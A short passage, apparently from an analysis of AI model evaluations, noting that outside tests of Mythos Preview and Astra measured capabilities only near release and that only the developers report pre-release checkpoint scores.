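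The outside tests measured the models' capabilities only at about the time of release. Checkpoint scores from the preceding months bear most directly on the fourth premise, because whether a developer knew early enough depends on them. For both Mythos Preview and Astra, the only account of those scores comes from the developer.
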